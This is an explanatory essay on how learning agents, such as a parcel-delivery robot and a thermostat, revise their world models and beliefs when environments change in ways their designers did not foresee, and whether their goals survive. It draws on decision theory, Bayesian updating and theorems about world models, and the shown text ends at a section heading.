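# How learning agents adapt to environments their designers did not foresee, and what happens to their goals

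## World models, goals and unforeseen situations

A learning agent, such as a delivery robot or a game-playing program, observes its surroundings, acts on them, and changes how it acts with experience. Its designers give it some knowledge of the setting it will work in and some measure of success, and both reflect what they could foresee. Most real settings are too intricate to describe in full, and they keep changing once the agent is in use. Haigh (1998), in *Situation-Dependent Learning for Interleaved Planning and Robot Execution*, argued from work on an office robot that an agent is bound to meet situations outside its design, however skilled and thoughtful its creator. One remedy is for the agent to revise its model of the world. But its goals concern the world as it models it, so revising the model may disturb them. Decision theorists, philosophers of belief and robotics researchers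 have each worked on parts of this problem.

### The parts of an agent

At each step an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a sonar reading, and takes an action. Its history is the record of its observations and actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out a more general form, in which the policy gives a probability for each possible action. Observations usually show only part of the state of the environment. For example, a robot at one end of a corridor cannot see the pallet at the other. The history fills in some of what is missing. It can help even an agent that sees the full present state, because past events carry information about how an unfamiliar environment works.

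An agent uses a world model to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu notes that it has covered video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and that some people count a policy as implicitly containing a world model. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, define it as an agent's internal representation of an environment, including its dynamics, rules, objects and causal relations. A model can be wrong about any of these. They also argue that an agent in a changing world must keep revising its model, since old knowledge may turn out to be incomplete, only partly applicable or obsolete.

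The remaining part is the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Much of machine learning instead uses rewards, which are numbers the agent receives step by step and whose total it tries to maximize. In this setting, a belief is only a probability in the world model, and a preference is only a difference between two utilities. Neither implies that the machine has an inner life.

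Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that an observer can also infer the goal from a policy and a world model, or the world model from a policy and a goal. The second inference is the paper's own result. Its example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. A competent robot chooses the option more likely to succeed, so its choice shows the observer which option that is. By posing many such either-or goals, the observer can work out the probabilities that govern the environment from the robot's choices alone. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles longer sequences of sub-goals.

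The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. If Richens and colleagues are right, however, an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a predictive model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one in. Their proof does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of an action, and it assumes that the agent observes its environment fully and that the environment's probabilities stay constant. The proof therefore gives a reason to think that capable agents have world models, but it does not show whether they can revise those models when the environment changes.

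### Choosing by expected utility

The standard rule for combining beliefs with preferences is to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *A* is an act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P<sub>A</sub>(o)* is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs *A*, and *U(o)* is the outcome's utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility,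 4.4 compared with 4. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

(Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate *P<sub>A</sub>(o)* when an agent's choice is evidence about a state that the choice cannot influence. In the example that follows the choice is no such evidence, and the rival methods agree.)

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mailroom to an office. The corridor takes 2 minutes, but an obstruction adds 10, and the robot learns of it only once it is inside. The route across the yard always takes 5 minutes. The utility of a trip is minus its length in minutes. The designers believed that the corridor is obstructed on 10% of trips, so the robot's model gives an expected time of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 minutes for the corridor, and the robot goes that way.

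Then a supplier starts unloading pallets in the corridor every morning. The corridor stays clear in the afternoon, but 60% of the robot's trips are in the morning. A fixed-knowledge agent's beliefs about how its world works came from its designer and do not change in use. Its model therefore still has an expected time of 3 minutes, although the actual average is now 8.

| Route | Minutes if corridor is clear | Minutes if pallets block it | Average at a 10% rate | Average at a 60% rate |
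|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Yard | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the chance of an obstruction is *p*, the corridor takes 2 + 10*p* minutes on average, which exceeds 5 minutes once *p* is above 0.3. The designers' figure did not have to be exact, since the corridor would still have been the better route at a true rate of 5% or 25%. The error matters only because the new rate is above 30%.

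Xavier, a robot much like this one, fetched and delivered items in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Its path planner chose the route with the best expected travel time, based on distance and the probability of a blockage. Its worst stretch was a lobby with food carts, tables and crowds. Haigh added a program that learned from records of the robot's trips how hard each stretch was to cross. After 17 recorded runs, the program had found that the lobby was slow around lunchtime. After another 42 runs, it also found a smaller slowdown in the late afternoon, which surprised Haigh. Students were coming to the lobby to study and eat when their classes ended. The researchers had tuned many of the planner's default estimates by hand but had not included this pattern. The evidence from the real robot covers only the learned estimates. Haigh compared routes before and after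 learning in a simulated building, and she scored them by the learned estimates themselves.

### Three grades of the unforeseen

Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, describes the kind of task illustrated by the pallets. An agent performs acceptably with its existing expertise until a sudden, unannounced change makes its performance worse. From limited experience, it must find out when the change happened and what revised expertise would work acceptably. The difficulty depends on how far the change lies outside the agent's model, which can be divided into three grades.

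The mildest kind of unforeseen situation is a rare event that the model already allows for. Suppose that, under the old conditions, the robot finds a ladder across the corridor and its trip takes 12 minutes. The model gave such trips a probability of 10%, so it does not need to change. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, call this surprise and distinguish it from novelty, because something can be very improbable in its context and still be familiar. For example, a chief executive's salary is far from the rest of the payroll, but everybody knows about it.

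The robot's model can also contain a wrong number or rule. Suppose it puts the rate of obstruction at 10% when the true rate is 60%. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change data shift, meaning that the probabilities in use differ from those in training while the categories stay the same. A robot that updates its rate from experience, usually by Bayesian learning, can correct the error. Once its estimate passes 30%, it switches to the yard and averages 5 minutes. A rule can be wrong in the same way, for instance if the model treats obstructions as independent when one blocked trip makes the next more likely to be blocked.

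The hardest case is a missing concept. Suppose the robot's model has no variable for the time of day. The robot can learn the overall rate perfectly and will then cross the yard on every trip. If it could tell mornings from afternoons, it would use the yard in the morning and the corridor in the afternoon, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 minutes per trip. No value of the single rate produces that policy. The robot that always crosses the yard also gets no evidence that its model is missing something, since each trip takes the 5 minutes that the model predicts.

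In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that arrives at a river just after the bridge has closed. Better estimates of bridge traffic would not help the car, which has to discover the concept of a car ferry to get across.

Whether an agent has a wrong rule or lacks a concept depends on what its model can express. Xavier made its lunchtime discovery by filling in numbers rather than forming a new concept, because Haigh had already included the time and date among the features from which the program could learn. For the same reason, testing an agent on altered versions of a familiar task can make it seem more adaptable than it is. Ying and colleagues complain that many benchmarks vary a game's starting positions, physics or look but keep its rules and objectives constant. They propose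 games in which the rules are hidden or change during play, so that a player has to work them out through limited interaction.

Novelty is therefore relative to an agent. According to *NovPhy* (2023), SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, defines novelty as situations that violate the implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) also ties novelty to a model and the set of hypotheses the model allows. Goel and colleagues give the example of a mass spectrometer, which may be wholly new to a diabetes patient but is everyday equipment to the doctor who uses it. Similarly, the pallets are new to the parcel robot but not to a porter who has seen the supplier's timetable.

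Researchers disagree about what exactly the relation is. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) measures novelty against a record of the world states the agent has encountered, and keeps this record outside the agent so that a state the agent has forgotten does not count as new. Goel and colleagues instead ask whether the agent can derive a representation of the thing from its current knowledge. Their test seems more useful for a machine that has to act, because such a machine can plan only with the knowledge it has.

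Goel and colleagues also sort novelties by their effect on the task. Some make every plan the agent can form fail until it learns about them, some make a particular action fail, some offer a shorter way to complete the task, and some make no useful difference. Investigating every unfamiliar object would keep the agent from delivering parcels, so it investigates a novelty mainly when it is having trouble with the task or the signs of change are very strong. Designers must still anticipate novelties to some extent to give the agent an initial set of categories, and Goel and colleagues treat the agent's means of representation as a hard limit on what it can capture.

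### Final and instrumental goals

When the robot gives up the corridor for the yard, it has changed its mind about something, and it matters what. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means. The distinction is already present in the theory of expected utility: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preference and acts as the objects of instrumental preference. Taking the corridor was an instrumental goal. It depended on the belief that the corridor is usually clear, and it lapsed with that belief. Fast delivery is the robot's final goal, and it stays as it was. Indeed the robot changes its route *because* it still prefers fast delivery. (The robot's owners presumably want quick parcels for some further reason, but nothing in the robot represents it.)

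An onlooker could not tell from the route alone whether the robot's belief or its goal had changed. Suppose the designers had left the belief at 10% and changed the goal, so that a parcel is worth something only if it arrives within 6 minutes. The robot would then arrive on time nine times in ten through the corridor and every time through the yard, so it would cross the yard, just as it would after learning about the pallets.

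An agent's goals may also need to change. Langley distinguishes descriptive knowledge, which represents the environment, from prescriptive structures he calls motives, which assign value to situations and activities. He argues that a full theory of learning in an open world must let both change. His example is an Olympic runner with a ruined knee, who does better to find value in golf or coaching than to keep entering races he cannot win. Langley warns, however, that an agent that sets its own standards might assign a high value to every situation, and then nobody could measure its success from outside. He suggests allowing only gradual changes but does not claim that this would be enough. The parcel robot, for example, could respond to the pallets by revising its utility function until 8 minutes counted as a good trip, and never try the yard.

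Most designers would want the parcel robot to revise its beliefs without changing its goal. That seems simple when the beliefs are about a route or how often it is obstructed. It is harder when the robot revises the concepts that define its goal, because a utility function over "parcels delivered" depends on the world model to determine what counts as a parcel and as a delivery. We therefore need to ask both how an agent that can rewrite its world model can adapt to a situation its designers did not foresee, and whether its goals survive when it does.

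## Deciding whether fixed knowledge is enough

An agent may not need to revise its beliefs if its designer can predict the conditions it will work in. According to Langley, the usual practice of training a system on many examples and then releasing it assumes that the environment will not change in important ways and that the system's expertise will remain accurate and appropriate. Both assumptions hold for many useful machines. A household thermostat, for example, turns on the heater whenever the room falls below a set temperature, and that rule can keep working for as long as the heater lasts.

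Langley's counterexample is a drone on an exploratory mission in the Amazon rainforest. A spider's web may tangle one of its rotors, a large bird may attack it from above, fog may dim its view, or humidity may cause short circuits in its camera controller. A designer could build in a response to any of these problems, but would have to think of the problem first.

### What built-in knowledge offers

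The most obvious advantage of fixed knowledge is speed. Bryson points out in *Modularity and Specialized Learning* that an agent in a rich environment must choose among many actions, that the merit of each depends on many circumstances, and that the agent has no time to search through them while it is working. Most of the search therefore has to happen earlier. Evolution did this for animals over billions of years, and designers do it for robots, drawing on what other engineers have learned.

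A fixed rule is also easier to predict and check. An engineer can test a thermostat by trying every setting on its dial, and it will follow the same rule in the customer's house. If the thermostat could rewrite its rule, the engineer would also have to test what it might learn. Bryson thinks changing a complicated intelligence is so risky that it is worthwhile only when the change is very likely to improve the agent's performance.

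Even an agent that learns needs a good deal of built-in knowledge. Learning is a search through possible models, and Langley argues that something must restrict the search. The stronger the restriction, the fewer examples the agent needs, which matters after a sudden change, when it has few examples to learn from. If the change affects only part of what the agent knows, its existing knowledge is a useful starting point. Starting from nothing is rarely practical. Reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error, typically takes many runs on a simulator, and there is no simulator for an unfamiliar environment.

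Bryson's own robot forms its beliefs from experience, using rules she designed for revising them. It keeps sixteen estimates of the distance to the nearest obstacle, one for each of its sides. She set in advance how much each side matters for a given direction of travel, and the robot fills in the distances. It ignores a sudden jump in a sonar reading unless the jump persists for two more readings. It remembers where it bumped into things but forgets after a few yards, because by then its estimate of its own position has drifted.

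Some beliefs have to come from experience. For example, a designer cannot know in advance how worn a robot's left wheel will be next spring. Bryson argues that an agent is best placed to learn the peculiarities of its own body and immediate surroundings. She gives this as one of two reasons why behaviour-based robotics, the school Brooks founded, stopped progressing before it reached animal-level intelligence. The other is that programming many behaviours to work together became too complicated.

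### The digger wasp

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. They illustrate the limits of fixed knowledge with a digger wasp, the Sphex. The female digs a burrow, stings a caterpillar and drags it to the entrance. She goes in to check the burrow, then drags the caterpillar inside and lays her eggs. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will do so dozens of times. Russell and Norvig conclude that the wasp cannot learn that her innate plan is failing.

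The evidence that real wasps behave this way is much weaker than the story suggests. Fred Keijzer, in *The Sphex Story* (2013), traced it to the nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's prey about forty times. Fabre also found wasps in another colony that gave up the routine after two or three interruptions and dragged their prey straight in. Later experiments also had mixed results. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the tidier version famous, and cognitive scientists kept repeating it as proof that insect behaviour is rigid. The anecdote shows how an agent could fail, but it is poor evidence that wasps fail that way. A second check is also not obviously foolish, because the burrow might have changed while the wasp was fetching her prey.

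Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines someone connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the air conditioner stays on. The thermostat's rule works only if it is connected to a heater, but the rule doesn't include that condition.

### Any agent as a table

A fixed thermostat and one that learns can both follow a program that never changes. If an agent has finitely many possible observations at each step and stops after a finite number of steps, we could write its policy as a table that lists an action for every possible history. For a learning agent, we would fill in the table by running its program on each history and recording its action. Richens and colleagues define an agent this way, as a mapping from histories and goals to actions.

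To see what learning looks like in a table, suppose the designer of a thermostat allows for the installer's mistake by giving the thermostat a starting probability of 1% that the device is a cooler. When the thermostat switches the device on, the next temperature reading rises nine times in ten if the device is a heater and falls nine times in ten if it is a cooler. Each fall therefore multiplies the odds that the device is a cooler by nine.

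| Readings with the device on | Probability that it is a cooler | Action when the room is cold |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | Switch on |
| One fall | 8% | Switch on |
| Two falls | 45% | Switch on |
| Three falls | 88% | Switch off |

The table is fixed from the start, but the thermostat's behaviour changes as its belief about the device changes. An ordinary thermostat also has a table, but its action depends only on the latest temperature.

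To replace learning with a table, a designer would have to enter an action for every possible history of observations. Thirty yes-or-no observations have 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, complete histories, and writing one entry per second would take 34 years. Sixty observations would take more than 36 billion years. The main difficulty, though, is knowing the right action for every history, including those that arise from situations nobody foresaw. A learning program is useful because it produces sensible entries that its designer never considered individually.

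### Frozen weights and changing beliefs

Many artificial agents are used with frozen weights, which means the numbers that training adjusted in their neural networks no longer change. Such an agent can still learn during use, so it isn't necessarily a fixed-knowledge agent. Training can give the network practice in a wide variety of situations, with several attempts at each, and reward it for doing better in the later attempts. This can produce a network that works out its situation from recent observations, much as the thermostat in the table does.

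*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an early large-scale example, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. The agent acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where two objects that touch may turn into something else, by rules that vary between tasks and are sometimes hidden. It trained on a vast range of these tasks, with a memory that carried over from one attempt to the next. On tasks outside its training set, it experimented and used what it discovered to do better. It adapted within minutes, roughly as fast as human players, without any change to its weights.

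More recent work has applied the method to physical robots. *LocoFormer* (Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal, 2025) trained a single network in simulation on computer-generated robot bodies with widely varying physical properties. The network's memory was long enough to include what happened before a previous fall. It could control legged and wheeled robots it had not trained on, and it coped with added weight and failed motors. In the most extreme cases, it fell in its first attempts and used that experience to control the robot better in later ones.

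In both agents, training fixes the weights, which determine how the agent responds to evidence, and only the contents of its memory change afterwards. In Levine's formal description, the agent updates its belief about the hidden state of the world with each observation, while its world model stays fixed. An agent that is unsure how its world works can treat the unknown facts as part of the hidden state and learn them through the same updating. Whether this counts as revising the world model is partly a matter of definition. The agent's predictions about the effects of its actions have changed, so it is not a fixed-knowledge agent, even though training determined how it learns. Its goal can stay the same as it learns. The Adaptive Agent receives a description of its goal separately from what it observes about the rules, so discovering a rule does not change the goal.

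This kind of adaptation has limits. Suppose the installer connects the thermostat to a fan that only stirs the air. The temperature will rise about as often as it falls, and the thermostat's belief will keep shifting between "heater" and "cooler", neither of which is right. A large network's limits are harder to find because nobody wrote down its list of possibilities. Tests on new tasks or new robot bodies show that the network can handle more than it trained on, but these tasks and bodies are usually similar to the ones in training.

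### What an agent must know to cope with change

How much an adaptable agent has to know is a question that admits a mathematical answer, at least under some assumptions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision after something has altered its environment. They represent the environment as a causal model: a set of variables, arrows from causes to their direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A shift is an outside intervention that fixes a variable at some value or transforms it by a rule, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy for the altered environment:

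$$\delta = E^{\pi^*}[U] - E^{\pi}[U]$$

Here *π\** is the best policy and *π* is the agent's. If the regret is zero after every such shift, an observer who saw the agent's policy for each shift could reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility, including the arrows and the probabilities. If the regret is never more than some small *δ*, the observer can reconstruct an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to *δ*, and it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with the causal model can find the best policy after any shift of this kind.

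Their result rests on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that its utility depends on, which excludes a robot that moves things around. They expect the result to extend to such agents but do not prove it. There must be no single policy that is best in every environment, or the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The observer must know the utility function, and the variables must include every common cause. The result has exceptions where effects cancel out exactly, but these make up a negligible share of possible environments. Finally, the agent is told which shift has occurred. This assumption makes the result stronger, because an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge.

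The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward where the patients have all had some treatment. Suppose that she must decide whether to discharge a patient. Discharging is worth 1 if the infection has cleared and −1 if it has not, and keeping the patient is worth 0. We want to find *p*, her probability that an antibiotic clears the infection. We tell her that a fraction *q* of the patients on the ward received the antibiotic and that the rest are certainly still infected, but not which patients are which. The expected utility of discharging a patient is

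$$q\,[p - (1-p)] - (1-q) = 2pq - 1$$

She should therefore start discharging patients when *q* reaches 1/(2*p*). If she switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* is 0.8. (If *p* is below one half, she never switches, and we would instead use a ward where the rest are certainly cured.) Repeating the exercise for patients who received no antibiotic gives a second probability. If the two differ, the antibiotic affects recovery, and we have learned this part of her causal knowledge from her decisions alone.

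If the doctor is imperfect, we can infer *p* less precisely. If her regret can be as high as 0.05, she might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.594 and *q* = 0.656, so we could conclude only that *p* is between about 0.76 and 0.84.

### New goals in an unchanged environment

The theorem by Richens and colleagues on general agents concerns many goals in one unchanging environment. Besides full observation, it assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The theorem measures failure relative to the best possible agent. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance. An observer can then estimate the probability *P* that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, with an error of at most

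$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again relies on the point where the agent switches its choice. The observer asks the agent to try an action 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, reaching *s′* at most *r* times or reaching it more than *r* times. If the true probability of reaching *s′* is 0.7, an optimal agent picks "more than *r*" while *r* is below 70 and "at most *r*" from then on, so the value of *r* at which it switches reveals the probability. Even quite unreliable agents must be accurate about these probabilities to succeed at long goals. If the true probability *P* is one half and an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 1,001 steps, the error in the estimate of *P* is still at most about 0.07.

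The bound is less useful for rare events. If *P* is 0.001 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one on goals of the same length, the bound is about 0.0015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may believe that the event never happens. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn such transitions, and some situations that a designer fails to foresee surely involve them.

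Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a warning light and a pump in a factory always come on together. An agent can pursue any goal there by predicting that both will come on, without knowing whether the light's circuit powers the pump or the reverse. If somebody disconnects the light, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the pump will still run. A wide range of skills in one setting is therefore weak evidence that an agent will adapt to another.

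Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions and questioned others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and agents that cannot see the full state, provided that *δ* is below one half. This covers even an agent to which every state looks the same, because its goals still concern the real states. To choose between goals, the agent has to know the odds of achieving each, even if it never finds out whether it succeeded. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A designer who wants an agent to learn about the world therefore has a reason to state its goals in terms of the world.

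In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure bound below 1, there is some sufficiently long goal on which it does worse than that bound. This result is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes a maximum goal length in advance. The result also doesn't cover agents that use their history, including adaptive agents with frozen weights. But the practical point seems right. In many tasks, success depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, and an agent can succeed while being badly wrong about everything else.

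Lu and colleagues therefore propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For each certified transition, the error has two parts, one that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* and one that shrinks with *δ*. This favors fixed knowledge, because a designer can concentrate on the transitions that matter. However, the procedure requires the true probability as an input, so it can confirm only that an agent knows something the tester already knows. It doesn't help with transitions that nobody thought to test.

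### Variables nobody listed

Richens and Everitt exclude shifts that change the set of variables, but these variables are the real causes at work in the environment, whether or not a designer listed them or the agent can observe them. Their theorem can therefore apply even when the novelty comes from a cause nobody had considered. Suppose that every infection the doctor has treated responded to antibiotics, and then a resistant strain arrives. The type of strain always mattered to recovery, although it had never varied among her patients. If she makes the best decisions for every possible mix of strains, her policies must encode how the type of strain affects recovery.

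The theorem does not show how she could have learned this from patients who all had the same strain. It is more useful in reverse. If her policies contain no information about strains, then under the theorem's assumptions she must do badly after some shift. A designer can draw the same conclusion about an agent whose fixed knowledge omits a relevant cause, but cannot tell which shift will expose the gap, how much harm it will do, or whether it will ever happen. The assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred is also harder to satisfy here, because an agent with no concept of a strain cannot understand that the strain has changed.

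An agent can acquire the missing knowledge after the change. Richens and Everitt's general result concerns only the policy the agent arrives at, so the agent may first gather data in the new environment. The data from before and after the change must then together be enough to identify the causal model. A correlation between two things is generally not enough, because it fits either direction of cause and effect. If the agent learns after deployment, the designer need not supply the knowledge, but the agent must still acquire it and may do badly until it does.

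Changes to the set of states also fall outside the theorem about general agents. Richens and colleagues note that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and will have to do some of its learning while in use. How fast it can learn is then limited by how fast it can interact with its environment.

### When each design is better

A rough calculation can help a designer choose. Let *p* be the probability that an important change occurs during the agent's working life, *L* the daily loss from acting on the outdated model, and *T* the number of days until a person notices and corrects it. Let *K* be the extra cost of an agent that learns, including additional testing and the mistakes it makes while learning. If the agent learns quickly, it is worth having when

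$$pLT > K$$

Suppose a greenhouse controller has a 5% chance of meeting such a change, the outdated model would cost $20 a day, and nobody would notice for 200 days. The expected loss is $200, so a learning controller is worthwhile if it costs an extra $100. If the grower checks the greenhouse often and would notice within 10 days, the expected loss is at most $10, and the fixed controller is better. The designer can make this estimate without knowing what the change will be. Records of how often similar machines have had problems may be enough to estimate *p*.

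Fixed knowledge is therefore a good choice when the setting is stable, when people can repair the agent soon after it goes wrong, or when mistakes made while learning would be intolerable, as with a machine that doses patients. Learning in use makes more sense for Langley's drone, which is far from any engineer, and for facts that vary from one machine or building to the next. Frozen weights with a memory are suitable when the designer can simulate the range of likely conditions but doesn't know which of them the agent will meet.

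All of this assumes that a learning agent can learn the right thing. The thermostat connected to a fan has the drawbacks of learning and none of the benefits, because neither of the two possibilities it can consider is true.

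## Choosing what the agent is able to believe

The thermostat's two possibilities made up its hypothesis space, the set of possible worlds or rules that an agent can give any credence. The designer of a learning agent has to choose this space and also a prior, which is the agent's probability for each hypothesis before it has any evidence. A poor prior usually slows learning, but the agent may be unable to learn at all if its hypothesis space is poor.

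### Conditioning on evidence

The standard way to revise probabilities is conditioning, or Bayesian updating. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis *h* by the probability that *h* gave to the evidence *e*, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(e \mid h')}$$

The new probabilities are the agent's posterior.

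For the parcel robot, let each hypothesis be a value of *p*, a constant chance that something blocks the corridor on any given trip. A convenient prior for an unknown chance is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*b*−1</sup> and whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the robot meets *k* blocks in *n* trips, conditioning turns Beta(*a*, *b*) into Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), so the new mean is

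$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as a record of *a* + *b* earlier trips in which the corridor was blocked *a* times. Only the mean of *p* matters for choosing the faster route on the next trip, because the corridor's expected time, 2 + 10*p* minutes, is linear in *p*.

Suppose the designers choose Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.1. After 6 blocks in 10 trips, the mean is 7/20 = 0.35. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the robot switches to the yard. Beta(100, 900) also has a mean of 0.1, but the same ten trips raise it only to 106/1010, or about 0.105. If pallets block 60% of trips, the mean after *n* trips is (100 + 0.6*n*)/(1000 + *n*), which passes 0.3 after about 667 trips, compared with 7 for Beta(1, 9). Each trip takes 3 minutes longer on average than crossing the yard, so the robot loses about 33 hours because of the designers' confidence.

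A strong prior also keeps the robot from overreacting to a few unlucky trips. Suppose the 10% figure is correct but the robot meets a block on each of its first three trips. With Beta(1, 9), the mean rises to 4/13, or about 0.31, and the robot gives up the better route. If it always takes the route that looks faster, it will never return, because crossing the yard gives it no evidence about the corridor. With Beta(100, 900), three blocks barely change the mean.

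A very low prior probability is much less of an obstacle than a prior probability of zero. Suppose the robot considers only a 10% rate and a 60% rate, and gives the 60% rate a prior probability of one in a million. Each block multiplies the odds of the 60% rate by 6, and each clear trip multiplies them by 4/9. After 12 blocks in 20 trips, the odds have grown by a factor of about 3.3 million, and the 60% rate has a probability of about 77%. If its prior probability had been zero, its probability would still be zero, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

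Designers can exclude the truth in this way without noticing. They might, for example, spread the prior evenly over rates from 0 to 20% because they consider anything higher absurd. When the pallets arrive, the robot's posterior will concentrate just below 20%. At that rate the corridor should take 4 minutes, so the robot will keep using it for as long as it runs, even though the trip actually averages 8 minutes. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally do not correct an error in the model itself.

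### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis space. Most guarantees for learning agents depend on it, and it is rarely true outside games and simulations. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world involves far more computation than the agent can do. Other agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy comes from some known class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in that class may itself lie outside it, in which case at least one player faces a strategy it had ruled out.

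To see what an agent learns in such cases, we need a measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution *P* to a hypothesis *Q* is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where *y* runs over the possible observations. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It grows large when *Q* gives a low probability to things that often happen.

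Under all of the parcel robot's hypotheses, the chance of a block is constant. In fact, pallets block 60% of trips, and all the blocked trips are in the morning. The divergences below are averaged over the time of day and use natural logarithms.

| Constant chance of a block | Divergence from the true pattern | Expected minutes in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 3 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 4 |
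| 50% | 0.69 | 7 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 10 |

The closest hypothesis is 60%, though it is still far from the truth. Each trip through the corridor typically multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by *e* raised to the difference between their divergences, so the odds favoring the 60% hypothesis over the 10% one roughly double with every trip.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of this. As observations accumulate, the posterior becomes confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the model meets some technical conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, explain that such results require the prior to give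 positive probability to hypotheses whose divergence is arbitrarily close to the minimum. They show by example that this isn't sufficient, and they add conditions that restrict the size or shape of the hypothesis space. The robot's model is a simple example of a kind that Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found to behave well under mild assumptions.

A camera in the corridor could keep the robot informed even when it crossed the yard. After 10,000 observations, the robot would be almost certain that the chance of a block was within one percentage point of 60%. It would still cross the yard on every trip and never find the 3.8-minute policy. Its narrow posterior would only mean that the other hypotheses in the space fit worse.

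Most agents also affect what they observe, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to such agents. Each agent's posterior comes to favour the hypotheses closest to the truth given the actions it has taken, so two agents with the same model in the same building can end up with different beliefs. If the robot worked only afternoons for a year, it would conclude that pallets almost never block the corridor, which would be badly wrong for mornings.

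Two hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth, and then the posterior may never settle. When the thermostat is connected to a fan, each reading multiplies the odds between "heater" and "cooler" by nine in one direction or the other. After 100 readings, ten more rises than falls would be unremarkable, but would put the odds at more than three billion to one in favour of a heater. Later readings will eventually reverse the odds, and then reverse them again.

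### When more data make things worse

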